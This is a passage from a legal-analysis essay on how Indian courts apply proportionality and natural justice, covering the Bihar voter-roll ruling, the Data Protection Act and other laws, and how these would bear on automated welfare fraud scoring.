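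The judges wrote that they had to see whether less intrusive measures were available and whether the Reserve Bank had at least considered them (paragraph 6.162). They found that it obviously had not considered them before issuing the circular (paragraph 6.164). But in August 2019, during the case, the Court had ordered the Reserve Bank to answer the exchanges' proposals, which included identity checks, minimum capital and insurance. The Reserve Bank answered each proposal, and the judges declined to examine those answers closely.

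The Court struck down the circular on other facts, listed in paragraph 6.167. In five years the Reserve Bank had not found that the exchanges had harmed the institutions it regulated. It had never banned the currencies themselves, and a government committee had at first thought a ban too extreme. The law firm AZB & Partners' *Supreme Court Decision on Regulation of Virtual Currencies* (2020) likewise attributes the result to the missing proof of loss. Bedi rightly complains that the Court left the necessity question unfinished, since it never made the Reserve Bank prove that no milder measure would work. But the ruling does require an authority that predicts harm to account for years in which that harm did not appear.

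The judgment also left a loophole. Under a 1978 precedent, an authority must normally defend an order by the reasons it gave at the time. The judges relaxed that rule at paragraph 6.126, partly because the Court had asked for the later reply. A department could cite that passage to defend software with accuracy tests it ran only after being sued.

The comparison with alternatives mattered most in the electoral bonds ruling of February 2024. Donors could buy bonds from the State Bank of India and give them to political parties without the public learning who had paid. The government said that the scheme kept illicit cash out of politics and protected donors' privacy. Five judges unanimously struck it down for violating voters' right to information under Article 19. They held that other lawful channels, such as electoral trusts that collect donations and pass them to parties, could also keep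 out illicit cash while limiting the voters' right less. They found that the government had not shown that this much secrecy was the least restrictive way to protect donors' privacy.

### Demonetisation and deference to experts

In November 2016 the government withdrew all 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes overnight, which made most of the country's cash by value unusable. In *Vivek Narayan Sharma v. Union of India* (2023), four of five judges upheld the decision. According to the bench in the later Bihar case, their reasoning on necessity was that bodies with the relevant expertise should choose the remedy for a complex problem. They considered judges not competent to decide whether another measure would have worked better, so courts should intervene only if the chosen one is manifestly arbitrary or unreasonable.

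A court that reasons this way still lists necessity among its four questions, but it no longer compares the measure with any alternative. The approach is easiest to defend for a decision like demonetisation, which officials had to keep secret and could not test in one district first. Neither reason applies to most software, which a department can announce beforehand and test in one district.

### The Bihar voter-roll ruling

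The Election Commission ordered a Special Intensive Revision of Bihar's electoral rolls on 24 June 2025, about five months before a state election. Everyone on the roll had to return a form by 25 July. Those who had not been on the 2003 roll, when the last intensive revision took place, also had to produce one of eleven documents to prove eligibility. The draft roll of 1 August omitted about 6.5 million of the 78.9 million registered voters. The Commission said that 2.2 million of them had died, 3.6 million had moved or could not be found, and 700,000 were on the rolls in more than one place. The final roll, published on 30 September, had 74.2 million names. In Bihar, the Commission did not use the software that it later used to flag voters in other states.

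Bihar voted in November 2025. On 27 May 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant and Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court of India upheld the revision in *Association For Democratic Reforms v. Election Commission of India*.

Section 21(3) of the Representation of the People Act, 1950 lets the Election Commission order a special revision of the electoral roll for "any constituency or part of a ..." and choose the procedure, provided it records its reasons. The petitioners argued that Parliament intended this as an exceptional measure for particular constituencies. The judges read "any" as "many" or "all" (paragraph 50), because otherwise the Commission would have to issue a separate order for each constituency even when its reasons applied to the whole state. They also held that the section's opening words, "notwithstanding anything contained in sub-section (2)", free the Commission from the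 procedure for ordinary revisions.

Tripathi, in *Tryst with the Constitution*, finds this part of the ruling hard to fault. An analyst in the Supreme Court Observer's *Bihar SIR Judgement* considers the reading of "any" defensible, but argues that such an open power calls for weighty reasons. The Commission's order mentioned general trends such as migration and urban growth, but did not explain why the yearly updates, reportedly 99 per cent accurate, were inadequate.

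The judges listed the four questions in their usual form at paragraph 62 and readily accepted the purpose, an accurate roll. On rational connection, the petitioners objected that the Commission had offered no data on how inaccurate the rolls were. The judges answered at paragraph 74 that migration, unreported deaths and duplicate entries were "matters of common administrative experience". That is a reasonable inference about a roll last checked door to door 22 years earlier, and the Commission's later count of 2.2 million dead voters supports it. But it does not show how the errors were spread across the state, which mattered for the next question.

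On necessity, the petitioners had proposed revising only the areas with known irregularities. At paragraph 78 the judges changed the question they had set at paragraph 62, writing that proportionality does not require the least restrictive measure "in the abstract" and that the chosen measure "must not be palpably arbitrary" in view of its objective. In paragraphs 79 to 81 they acknowledged that the demonetisation ruling concerned economic policy, but held that its observations "apply squarely" because the Commission also has specialised knowledge. At paragraph 82 they said a targeted revision "may not have been adequate" for a problem that ran through the whole roll. At paragraph 83 they added that the existence of alternatives does not make a measure unconstitutional unless the measure is shown to be clearly excessive or without reasonable justification.

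In effect, that last step moves the burden of proof to the petitioners. The judges assumed how errors were distributed, though they could have asked the Commission for a sample of error rates by constituency. If the rolls were about equally bad everywhere, the evidence would have ruled out the targeted alternative. If most errors came from a few cities, the Commission would have had to explain why it made everyone else return a form within a month.

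At the balancing stage, the judges asked whether the conditions were so onerous as to "effectively negate" the right to vote, and decided they were not (paragraph 92). They wrote that proportionality does not demand perfection (paragraph 94) and found no "widespread or systemic" disenfranchisement in the data (paragraph 95). The figures in the judgment are not enough to establish whether that finding is correct. The Commission added 2.15 million voters between the draft and the final roll, but the judges did not separate people it had wrongly left out from people registering for the first time. The Commission also argued that nobody had appealed against the 366,000 deletions it made after the draft. The lack of appeals could mean that the deletions were correct, or that the people affected did not know about them or could not manage an appeal.

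The judges relied heavily on safeguards, many of which the Court itself had ordered while the revision was under way. At paragraph 97 they conceded that the process as first designed "did raise legitimate concerns" about documents, transparency and access. They then described how their interim orders had dealt with each:

- On 14 August the Court told the Commission to publish the list of the 6.5 million omitted voters, with reasons.
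- On 22 August it directed twelve political parties to have their local agents help voters file claims.
- On 1 September it arranged for legal-aid volunteers to help as well.
- On 8 September it made the Commission accept Aadhaar cards as a twelfth document, as proof of identity but not of citizenship.

The Court therefore upheld the revision "as conducted", with these corrections. An authority planning a similar exercise could take the ruling as permission to start with a poor design and let judges correct it. That works only if somebody sues quickly and the court responds before the harm occurs.

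In *Lal Babu Hussein* (1995), the Court held that officials must presume that people already on the roll were properly registered, and must follow the removal procedure before striking them off. The 2026 bench held that this applies only to disputes about individual voters, not to a systematic check of the whole roll (paragraphs 113 to 115). The Supreme Court Observer analyst points out that the 1995 judges had mentioned removal through "a special revision, whether intensive or otherwise". The 2026 judges quoted that sentence at paragraph 109, so their claim that the earlier bench had not considered intensive revisions is hard to accept.

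The judges kept the presumption but weakened it. It shapes the safeguards a voter gets but does not stop the Commission from asking her to prove her eligibility again. The judges also held that the revision preserved the substance of the rule requiring notice before deletion, because a voter missing from the draft roll could still file a claim. In practice, a person who did not return the form had to notice that their name was missing and file that claim.

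The judges allowed the Commission to look into citizenship only to decide who belongs on the electoral roll. A deletion does not make anyone a foreigner, and the Commission must refer such cases to the authority that decides citizenship. The judges wrote at paragraph 179 that the authority must rule before the next election "in any event", but they used "preferably" in the formal directions at paragraph 186.

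### Objections to the Bihar reasoning, and its defence

Tripathi accepts that specialised bodies deserve some deference, but he objects that two judges rewrote the necessity condition without engaging with the larger benches that had formulated it. He argues that the comparison of alternatives should have included timing, because a revision held well before the election might have burdened voters less. He also notes that the repeated court orders may be evidence of a flawed process, and that a voter who wins her appeal after polling day has still missed her chance to vote in that election.

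A second objection is that demonetisation is a poor analogy. Adarsh Anand, in Bar and Bench's *Yes SIR, no voters*, argues that demonetisation was economic governance, while the other measure decided who could take part in democracy. The distinction is reasonable, because judges usually defer to economic policy on the ground that voters can punish a government that gets it wrong. That check is weaker when the policy determines who can vote.

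Anand also reports that Muslims made up 24.7 per cent of the voters first flagged in Bihar but 32 per cent of the 323,000 whom the Commission deleted after checking. His total is lower than the judgment's 366,000, and he does not explain how he established voters' religion, so the figures should be treated with caution. Even if they are accurate, they would not prove bias, because the groups may differ in migration or paperwork. But a court should ask the authority to explain such a disparity, and the judges did not.

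The Supreme Court Observer analysis makes a weaker argument that relying on the 2003 roll restricts voting according to when a person became a citizen, a restriction the Court rejected in 2024. But most people who joined the roll after 2003 were presumably already citizens who had turned 18 or moved.

Anmol Jain is less critical of the ruling. In *Power Without Oversight* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), he calls its proportionality analysis "methodologically sound". He instead criticizes the surrounding institutions, because the government has the decisive say in appointing the election commissioners and Parliament does little to check them. He also faults the Court for letting the revision go ahead before the election.

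The best argument for deference appears in the cryptocurrency ruling, which quotes a long passage by Lord Reed of the United Kingdom's Supreme Court. Lord Reed cited an American judge's remark that any judge with imagination can think of something slightly less drastic in almost any situation. If that were enough to strike down a law, hardly any would survive. Lord Reed's test addresses this concern, because a milder alternative counts against the state only if it would not have unacceptably compromised the objective. A court can apply that test and still give great weight to the Election Commission's knowledge of local conditions when assessing its evidence. But the court has to look at an alternative, and the Commission has to present evidence of why it would fall short, which the Bihar judges did not require.

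### What scholars say has gone wrong

Commentators noticed the pattern long before the Bihar ruling. On the blog Law and Other Things, the lawyer Abhinav Chandrachud summarised a study of cases decided after the Supreme Court first endorsed proportionality in 2000. He found that judges had kept applying the Wednesbury standard under the new name. Paragraph 78 of the Bihar judgment fits his description, since "palpably arbitrary" is close to the Wednesbury question of whether any reasonable authority could have acted this way.

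Aparna Chandra's *Proportionality in India: A Bridge to Nowhere?* (2020) examines the period after the Court formally adopted the four conditions. Her diagnosis, which Bedi builds on, is that judges defer to the state by not demanding enough evidence from it, and that this "severely restricts the ability of the doctrine to re-shape legal culture". On this view, better wording of the test would not help much. Lakra thinks the wording is also at fault, and rejects both the German version of necessity and the Bilchitz version that the Aadhaar majority endorsed.

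The Aadhaar and Bihar judgments support Chandra's and Bedi's emphasis on proof. Both benches stated the necessity condition in nearly the same words as *Modern Dental College*, yet upheld the measure without requiring the state to show why the proposed alternatives would fail.

### Which rulings bind

| Ruling | Judges | Result for the state | How the judges handled alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
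| *Modern Dental College* (2016) | 5 | Won | Required that none similarly achieve the purpose |
| Aadhaar (2018) | 5, by majority | Mostly won | Adopted Bilchitz's comparison, then applied a stricter version against the petitioners |
| Phone tapping (2019) | 2, High Court | Lost | Did not reach the question |
| Kashmir internet (2020) | 3 | Told to review its orders | Required the least restrictive measure but did not examine any |
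| Cryptocurrency (2020) | 3 | Lost | Asked whether the authority had considered them |
| Demonetisation (2023) | 5, by majority | Won | Left the choice to experts |
| Electoral bonds (2024) | 5 | Lost | Compared them and found less restrictive ones |
| Bihar voter rolls (2026) | 2 | Won | Asked only whether the measure was manifestly excessive |

The Bihar ruling came from two judges, who cannot overrule a bench of five. If its paragraph 78 conflicts with *Modern Dental College* or the electoral bonds ruling, a High Court should follow those larger benches. But the Bihar judges relied on the demonetisation ruling, which also came from five judges, so a petitioner has to show that demonetisation was a special case. She can argue that it concerned the currency, and that the five judges in the electoral bonds case, deciding a year later, compared alternatives when political rights were at stake.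 The state will answer that the Bihar ruling is the most recent and that it extended the deferential approach to voting. Until a larger bench settles the matter, a judge can find respectable authority for either approach.

The Bombay ruling has less formal weight. It binds lower courts in the Bombay High Court's territory, while other High Courts may treat it as persuasive.

### What each approach would demand of software

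None of these rulings concerned an automated decision system, so applying them to one is an inference. Suppose the pension department defends its fraud score before a judge who follows the stricter rulings. Under the cryptocurrency ruling, she would want evidence that ineligible pensioners cost the scheme a significant amount. She would also want test results showing how many of the people the software flagged were ineligible, and how many ineligible people it missed. Following the electoral bonds ruling, she would compare the score with home visits, and under Barak's rule the department would have to supply the figures. If the department had deleted its logs, she could follow the Bombay judges and draw an inference against it.

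None of these rulings requires error rates by group. A petitioner would have to argue for them from the balance condition and from equality under Article 14. The overall error rate, 40 per cent in the pension example, can be very different from the rate for a particular group. If 5,000 of the 20,000 people cut off were widows and 3,500 of those widows were eligible, the error rate would be 70 per cent for widows and 30 per cent for everyone else.

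If the judge follows the Bihar ruling, the department could argue that pension fraud is a matter of common experience and that its officials used their expertise to choose the software. It could point to a notice and an appeal, and argue that 8,000 wrong decisions among a million pensioners are neither widespread nor systemic. The widow would have to show that the software was manifestly excessive, and the department would hold the data she needed to do so.

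Her lawyer would still have two answers from the Bihar judgment. The judges deferred to a body that the Constitution puts in control of the electoral rolls, and a department that bought a model from a company has no comparable claim to deference. They also wrote, at paragraph 102, that courts must assess proportionality by how a measure is implemented, "not in the abstract". So the department could not rely on an appeal procedure that existed on paper if the widow had spent a year trying to use it.

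## What Indian statutes authorise and what they omit

A court compares a measure with its alternatives only after the state has cited a law that authorises it. The widow's pension department could cite the government order that set up the pension scheme, the tender through which it bought the fraud model, or a sentence in a pension statute about verifying eligibility. Indian courts treat these three sources very differently.

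### Orders, tenders and broad powers

The government can do some things without a statute. In *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), publishers complained that Punjab had taken over the school textbook trade without legislation. The Supreme Court allowed the takeover because the publishers had no right to have their books chosen, but said the government would need a specific law to encroach on private rights. A state can therefore pay pensions under an executive order, but it cannot use that order to limit a fundamental right.

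In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), the police had arrested a man for robbery and released him for lack of evidence, then kept watch on him and knocked on his door at night. The state relied on its police regulations. The Supreme Court held that these were not "law" because they were a department's instructions to its own officers and had no basis in statute. It struck down the night visits but let the rest of the surveillance stand, although it rested on the same regulations, because the majority thought that watching a man's movements infringed none of his rights. The Court's 2017 privacy ruling rejected that view of privacy, so the lack of a law now counts against far more official conduct, including the collection and matching of personal data. Rahim (2026), in *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India*, challenges the surveillance of a protest in Delhi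 on this ground, arguing that police standing orders are not the kind of law that the 2017 ruling requires.

A tender is an even weaker legal basis, because it invites companies to bid and the resulting contract binds only the department and the company. The majority in the Aadhaar case held that a contract could not authorise the use of Aadhaar.

Rules made under an Act count as law if they stay within the power the Act grants, so disputes are usually about how broad that power is. In December 1996 the Supreme Court held that the Telegraph Act of 1885 could authorise phone tapping without mentioning the technology, but that the power needed safeguards. The government had never made rules to prevent abuse, so the judges wrote some themselves. They limited who could sign an order and how long it lasted, and created the review committee whose missing approvals later counted against the state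 in the Bombay phone-tapping case.

Courts can also strike down a power for being too loose. In *District Registrar and Collector v. Canara Bank* (2005), which Rahim also cites, the Court struck down a state amendment that let a revenue officer authorise "any person" to inspect documents, including a bank's customer records, without any reason to suspect the customer. By contrast, the Bihar judges read a power to revise the roll of "any constituency" as covering a whole state at once. The widow's lawyer would cite *Canara Bank* against a clause that merely lets the department "verify eligibility", and the department would cite the Bihar ruling. No Indian precedent settles whether such a clause covers scoring a million people.

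### The Data Protection Act

*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Ministry of Law and Justice, 2023) is India's general law on personal data. Under the Act, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a "data fiduciary", and a government department can be one. Fiduciaries may process personal data only with the person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" in Section 7. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2025) contain the details.

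Most of the Act is not yet in force. The commencement notification of 13 November 2025, reproduced in MYND Integrated Solutions' *G.S.R. 843(E)* (2025), staggered the start dates:

| Provision | Effect | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Section 44(3) | Narrows the right to information | November 2025 |
| Sections 18–26 | Set up the Data Protection Board | November 2025 |
| Section 7 | Lets the state process data without consent for benefits and legal functions | May 2027 |
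| Section 8 | Makes fiduciaries responsible for accuracy and security | May 2027 |
| Sections 11–14 | Give people rights over their data | May 2027 |
| Section 17 | Exempts state agencies and some kinds of processing | May 2027 |
| Sections 28 and 33 | Let the Board hold inquiries and impose penalties | May 2027 |

The government restricted access to official records eighteen months before giving people any rights over their own records. The ministry has since proposed bringing some dates forward, according to Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*.

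### Benefits without consent

Section 7(b) lets the state process a person's data to "provide or issue" a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. It may do so if the person has previously consented to the state's processing of their data for any benefit of this kind, or if the data is in a state database that the central government has notified. In the Act's illustration, a pregnant woman signs up for a maternity programme, and the government may then use her data to decide whether she qualifies for other prescribed benefits. Rule 5 extends this to schemes created by government policy without a statute.

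Suppose the pension department runs its fraud model after May 2027. Land records are in a state database, and so are electricity bills if a state company supplies the power. The central government could perhaps notify deposit records held by state-owned banks, because the Supreme Court treats those banks as part of the state, but not those held by private banks. The widow's lawyer could also argue that a department searching for people to remove is not using the data to "provide or issue" anything. The department would reply that checking eligibility is part of providing a pension.

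If Section 7(b) applies, the Rules require the department to use only the data it needs, make reasonable efforts to keep it accurate, and tell the widow that it is processing her data and whom she can ask about it. Section 7(c) covers any function that the state performs "under any law", and the Rules attach no such requirements to it. A department with a pension statute would therefore prefer Section 7(c).

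The Act does not clearly supply the authority needed to meet the legality requirement. Section 4 allows processing "only in accordance with" the Act, which is a condition on people who process data and does not read like a grant of power to officials. Section 7(c) covers functions that another law has already given the state. A government lawyer could still argue that Parliament, by listing benefits in Section 7(b), approved the matching of databases for them. That argument would be reasonable for an ordinary eligibility check but much weaker for a model that stops payments, since Section 7(b) does not mention withdrawing a benefit.

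### No right concerning automated decisions

Sections 11 to 14 of the Act give people the right to see a summary of their data, have it corrected or erased, complain, and nominate someone to exercise these rights after their death or incapacity. The word "automated" appears in the Act's definitions, but no section lets a person learn that software decided their case, get an explanation, or ask an official to decide again. The European Union's data protection regulation, by contrast, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to human intervention when such decisions are permitted with consent or under a contract.

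Section 8(3) comes closest. A fiduciary likely to use personal data for a decision affecting someone must ensure the data is complete, accurate and consistent. That would help someone like Syed Ali, the rickshaw puller from the first section, because linking him to another man's car makes his record wrong. It would do little for the widow. Her bills, land records and deposits may all be correct, and the error lies in what the model inferred from them.

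Even the right to see and correct data applies only against a fiduciary to whom the person "has previously given consent". Someone who consented when she enrolled for her pension can argue that she qualifies, but someone whose data came from a notified database without her consent has hardly any basis for that argument.

The widow can still complain to the department, which may take up to ninety days to respond. If she loses, she can go to the Data Protection Board, which has six months to finish an inquiry and can extend that by three months at a time. She would miss three payments, or 6,000 rupees, before the department had to reply, and another six before the Board had to decide. The Board can impose a penalty of up to 500 million rupees for a breach of the accuracy duty, but the money goes to the Consolidated Fund of India, not to her, so a penalty paid by a central ministry would return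 to the central government. The Board can also fine her up to 10,000 rupees, five months' pension, for a false or frivolous complaint.

Rule 13(3) is the only rule that mentions "algorithmic software". It requires "significant" data fiduciaries, whom the central government selects, to check that such software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It covers software for hosting, displaying, storing, sharing and similar handling of data, but does not list scoring people or making decisions about them. The government could designate a welfare ministry as significant, and the ministry would then also have to assess its systems every year. The assessor's report would go to the Board, but the Rules do not require anyone to publish it.

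### The exemptions in Section 17

Section 17 removes much of this protection for two kinds of state activity. Under Section 17(1)(c), most duties, including the duty to keep data accurate, and all the rights cease to apply when someone processes data in the interest of preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting an offence or a breach of any law. The duty to keep data secure still applies. The neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and for courts apply only where the processing is "necessary", but Section 17(1)(c) does not include that word.

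A welfare department could also use this exemption, though Parliament presumably wrote it with the police in mind. If the department describes its model as a way to detect false claims, it can argue that it owes the widow neither accurate data nor an answer to her complaint. She could reply that many ineligible pensioners have broken no law. They may have inherited a field or been enrolled by a careless clerk, and a department that looks for them is checking eligibility. That distinction ought to succeed, but she would need a court to enforce it.

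Section 17(2)(a) goes further by letting the central government exempt a state agency from the whole Act in the interests of sovereignty, security, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, or preventing incitement to certain crimes. The section does not require the government to show that the exemption is necessary, to limit its duration or to let anyone review it. Section 41 requires ministers to lay the Act's rules and some notifications before Parliament, but not notifications under Section 17. The law firm ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) describes the position of a person whose data such an agency holds as "a regulatory vacuum rather than a diminished one". The Constitution still applies to an exempt agency, so she can go to a High Court, but she has no statutory duty to rely on.

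### The right to information

Citizens can obtain official records under the Right to Information Act of 2005, and journalists and activists depend on it to find out how government software works. Until November 2025, officials could withhold personal information if it had no connection with any public activity or interest, or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they had to release it if the larger public interest justified doing so. Section 44(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 replaced these conditions with an exemption for "information which relates to personal information".

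The amendment gives departments no new ground for withholding a match threshold, error rate or contract, because these are not personal information. Someone who wants to show that software wrongly cancelled food cards, however, has to find the families, visit them and compare their circumstances with the official record, and an official can now refuse to release the list of families because it contains names. The 2005 Act also requires departments to publish details of the beneficiaries of subsidy programmes, and the petitioners in the Supreme Court argue that the amendment conflicts with this duty.

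Parliament did not change Section 8(2) of the 2005 Act, which still lets an authority release exempt information if the public interest outweighs the harm. The petitioners say this does not save the amendment. They have a point, because the public interest used to limit the exemption itself, whereas Section 8(2) is worded to permit the authority to disclose.

### The challenge in the Supreme Court

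Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for the right to information, brought the lead case, *Venkatesh Nayak v. Union of India*. According to Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), he challenges Section 44(3), the exemptions in Section 17, and the government's power to demand information from fiduciaries. He also objects to the committees that choose the Board's members, because government secretaries dominate them and the government will often be the party complained about. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, is among those who have filed connected petitions. One of these petitions cites the Act's lack of compensation for victims of a data breach.

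On 16 February 2026 the Court asked the government to respond, declined to suspend the Act and said that a larger bench should hear the case. ThePrint reported that the bench had three judges. The bench that heard the petitioners on 7 August, led by Chief Justice Surya Kant, also had three, and said it would examine whether a law can impose a blanket ban on disclosing personal information. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reported that in late October the Court issued notice on a request to suspend the challenged provisions and set the next hearing for 17 November. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) adds that the pending petitions were listed for the same day.

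The challenge to Section 44(3) is the stronger one under the proportionality test. Petitioners usually have to propose a hypothetical milder alternative to the law they challenge, and the Aadhaar majority dismissed those proposed in that case. For Section 44(3), the milder alternative is the clause that Parliament repealed, which officials had applied for twenty years. That clause protected privacy and allowed for the public interest. The government would have to show that the clause had exposed people's private lives too often.

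The case against Section 17 depends on which version of the test the Court applies. Nayak argues that the section lacks the safeguards against abuse that the Court demanded in its 2020 ruling on factory hours. If the judges treat safeguards as a separate condition, Section 17(2)(a) will probably fail, since it contains none. If they ask only whether the state might sometimes need to exempt an intelligence agency, the answer is plainly yes. They might also wait to rule until the section is in force and the government has exempted a particular agency.

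### The Identification Act

The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022 replaced a colonial law of 1920 that let the police take photographs, fingerprints and footprints. The new Act expressly authorises them to take "measurements", a term that also covers palm prints, iris and retina scans, physical and biological samples and their analysis, and "behavioural attributes" such as handwriting.

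The 2022 Act also covers more people than the 1920 law, under which the police could take an arrested person's prints only if the suspected offence carried at least a year of rigorous imprisonment. The new Act applies to anyone convicted of or arrested for any offence, anyone whom a magistrate has ordered to give security for good behaviour, and anyone in preventive detention. Some of those arrested for lesser offences may refuse to give biological samples, but not the other measurements. The National Crime Records Bureau, the central agency that runs police databases, keeps the records for 75 years. It must destroy the records of anyone with no earlier conviction who is released without trial or finally acquitted, unless a court or magistrate orders otherwise.

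Rahim argues that the Act gives the police no power over people who merely attend a protest. He cites Section 5 but does not mention that it lets a magistrate order "any person" to give measurements if that would help an investigation. The state might rely on that power, but it requires a magistrate's order, so it cannot justify scanning a crowd.

Several people have challenged the Act itself. On 25 February 2026 the Delhi High Court asked the government to respond to a petition that relies on Articles 14, 20(3) and 21 (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre, NCRB Response On Plea Against Law*, 2026). The two students who filed it allege excessive collection of personal data (Asianet Newsable, *Delhi HC notice to Centre on plea challenging new criminal data law*, 2026). Rahim's petition lists two further cases, *Harshit Goel v. Union of India* and *Sahibe Alam v. Union of India*, as pending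 in the Supreme Court. That may be the wrong court, since Goel, a lawyer, went to the Delhi High Court in 2022, and *Sahibe Alam* may be the students' case there.

A challenge under Article 20(3), which protects an accused person from being compelled to be a witness against himself, will be difficult, because eleven judges of the Supreme Court held in 1961 that giving fingerprints or a handwriting sample does not make someone a witness. A privacy challenge is stronger. The state would have to explain why it needs the iris scan of a person arrested for a petty offence and why it may keep it for 75 years after a conviction. The 1920 law, which was in use for a century, is again a narrower alternative.

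### Software in the rural jobs law, and the decision not to legislate on AI

Welfare departments have usually introduced software without seeking legislative approval. Under the rural jobs guarantee of 2005, the central ministry issued instructions requiring workers' attendance to be recorded through a phone app and their wages to be paid through Aadhaar. Parliament replaced that law in December 2025 with the Viksit Bharat Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act. The new Act itself provides for biometric authentication and for artificial intelligence in planning, audits and fraud control. A worker who loses wages because of a fraud flag will find it harder to argue that no law authorised the software, but she can still argue that naming artificial intelligence as an audit tool does not authorise officials to withhold wages on its output alone.

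In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which concluded that India did not need a separate AI law given the current assessment of risks. The Guidelines rely on existing legislation, including the Data Protection Act, together with voluntary commitments and targeted amendments where gaps appear. There is already a gap for decisions by officials, because the Data Protection Act has no provision on automated decisions and exempts much of what the state does. The Guidelines also recommend that people should be able to understand AI systems and complain about them, but claimants cannot enforce these recommendations.

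In December 2025 Bharti Pardhi, a member of the governing party, introduced a private member's bill on AI ethics and accountability. Members use such bills to raise a subject, and Parliament has not passed one since 1970. The ministry's February 2026 amendment to its internet rules requires platforms to label AI-generated content but does not deal with official decisions.

### Whether a statute makes a difference

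Lawyers who challenge government software often argue first that no statute authorises it. A petitioner can prove this without knowing the software's threshold or error rate, and the state cannot rebut it by claiming expertise. The state lost partly on this ground in both *Kharak Singh* and the Aadhaar ruling on mobile phones.

The argument is weaker than it looks when the software controls a benefit, because the department will say that it has limited no right and has only declined to pay someone who does not qualify. If the judge accepts that, the legality requirement does not apply, as happened with most of the surveillance in *Kharak Singh*. If the judge finds that a right is at stake, the department can look for authority in a broad phrase of an existing Act. If it finds none, the legislature can pass a new Act, even after the system is in use, as Parliament did with the Aadhaar Act.

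Critics of the newer laws have the opposite worry, that a short clause satisfies the legality requirement and protects nobody. The rulings partly support them. When a statute exists, courts also tend to defer to the government on the later questions of the proportionality test, as the Supreme Court seems to have done for the welfare conditions in the Aadhaar ruling. One vague sentence in a statute may therefore help the government on both legality and those later questions.

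However, even a thin statute sets limits that a petitioner can use. Rahim's argument that the Identification Act does not cover protesters depends on Parliament having listed the people it does cover, and the widow could hold her department to the words "provide or issue". Other constitutional requirements also still apply when a statute authorises the state's action. If the legislature gave the pension department express power to score pensioners, the widow would lose her argument on legality, but Article 21 would still require the department to follow a fair procedure before stopping her pension.

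## Notice, reasons and a hearing when software decides

The widow whose pension stopped can also challenge how the department reached its decision, without relying on her privacy or the lack of a statute. Natural justice requires officials to tell her what they propose to do and on what grounds, listen to her answer, decide without bias and usually give reasons. The duty arises whenever a decision has "civil consequences", which Chandrachud (2023), in *State Bank of India & Ors Versus Rajesh Agarwal & Ors*, took to include material deprivation as well as injury to property or liberty. So the department cannot avoid this duty by arguing that it limited no right and only declined to pay.

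A claimant stands to win less by challenging the procedure. The court examines how officials reached the decision but leaves the choice itself to them, so success usually means that the department must decide again. But judges are less likely to defer on procedure, because they can tell whether the department sent a letter without expertise in fraud models.

### From a passport to a fraud label

In 1977 the government impounded Maneka Gandhi's passport and refused to tell her why. In her case, decided in 1978, the Supreme Court established that procedure under Article 21 must be just, fair and reasonable, basing this rule on Article 14's ban on arbitrary action. In 1985 the Court added that a breach of natural justice is itself a breach of Article 14.

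The 1978 ruling did not guarantee a hearing in advance. As the Supreme Court of India (2023) noted in MediaOne, Justice Bhagwati accepted that officials could impound a passport first and hear its holder afterwards, because a warning would defeat the purpose of impounding it. That reason hardly applies to the widow, who if warned could at worst collect another 2,000 rupees.

Judges now treat the duty to give reasons as a third principle of natural justice, alongside the right to a hearing and the right to an unbiased decision-maker. Reasons expose simple mistakes and allow a higher court to review a decision. The MediaOne judges cited a British case from 1982 in which a chief constable removed a trainee officer, partly because of a report that he and his wife lived a "hippy" life on a farm. The report was false and came from a mistaken address, but nobody asked the officer about it. Software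 makes the same kind of mistake when it records one man's car as another's, and asking the person affected would usually expose it.

The *Rajesh Agarwal* case concerned the Reserve Bank's 2016 directions on labelling a borrower's account a fraud. The label shut a company and its directors out of bank credit for five years or more, and banks reported the matter to the police. The directions did not mention a hearing. One director said he learned of the label only when investigators searched his home.

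The banks argued that speed mattered and that a warning would help fraudsters. Chandrachud, by then Chief Justice, answered that the directions allowed six months, which left time for a notice and a reply. He held that courts should read a hearing into rules that do not mention one, unless a hearing would paralyse the whole process. The banks also pointed out that borrowers had taken part in the audits. Chandrachud held that this was not enough, because a person must be able to explain the evidence, learn what action the authority proposes, and argue against it. By the same reasoning, the form the widow filled in when she enrolled does not count as a hearing about her fraud score.

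The High Courts in Calcutta and Delhi then took "hearing" to mean a meeting in person. Two judges of the Supreme Court of India rejected that reading in *State Bank of India versus Amit Iron Private Limited & Ors* (2026). They held that a bank acts fairly if it sends a detailed notice, supplies its evidence, considers a written reply and issues a reasoned order. But they also held that the bank must give the borrower the full audit report, not only its conclusions, because the body of the report contains the reasons. The bank may black out only passages that affect the privacy of third parties, and must record why.

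The borrowers relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the United States Supreme Court required an oral hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments, partly because many recipients could not write an effective reply. The Indian judges declined to follow it because Indian precedents let the authority choose the form of the hearing. A written reply suits a company with accountants better than it suits an elderly pensioner who may be unable to read. The widow could still argue that her circumstances call for a meeting, because the judges repeated that fairness depends on the facts. She would have to show more than the lack of an oral hearing, which they ruled does not by itself invalidate a decision.

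### Officials who relied on unverified output

Tax officials have already lost cases on these principles after apparently relying on the output of AI tools. *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, decided by the Bombay High Court on 6 October 2025, concerned an assessing officer who had raised a company's taxable income from 30.9 million rupees to 279.1 million. According to the order, reproduced in TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier's Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025), the officer disallowed purchases of 21.6 million rupees, saying that a supplier had not answered a notice, although the supplier had sent a reply of about 100 pages. He also added 226.6 million rupees for loans from the company's directors without warning the company or showing his calculation, and cited three nonexistent judgments to support his method.

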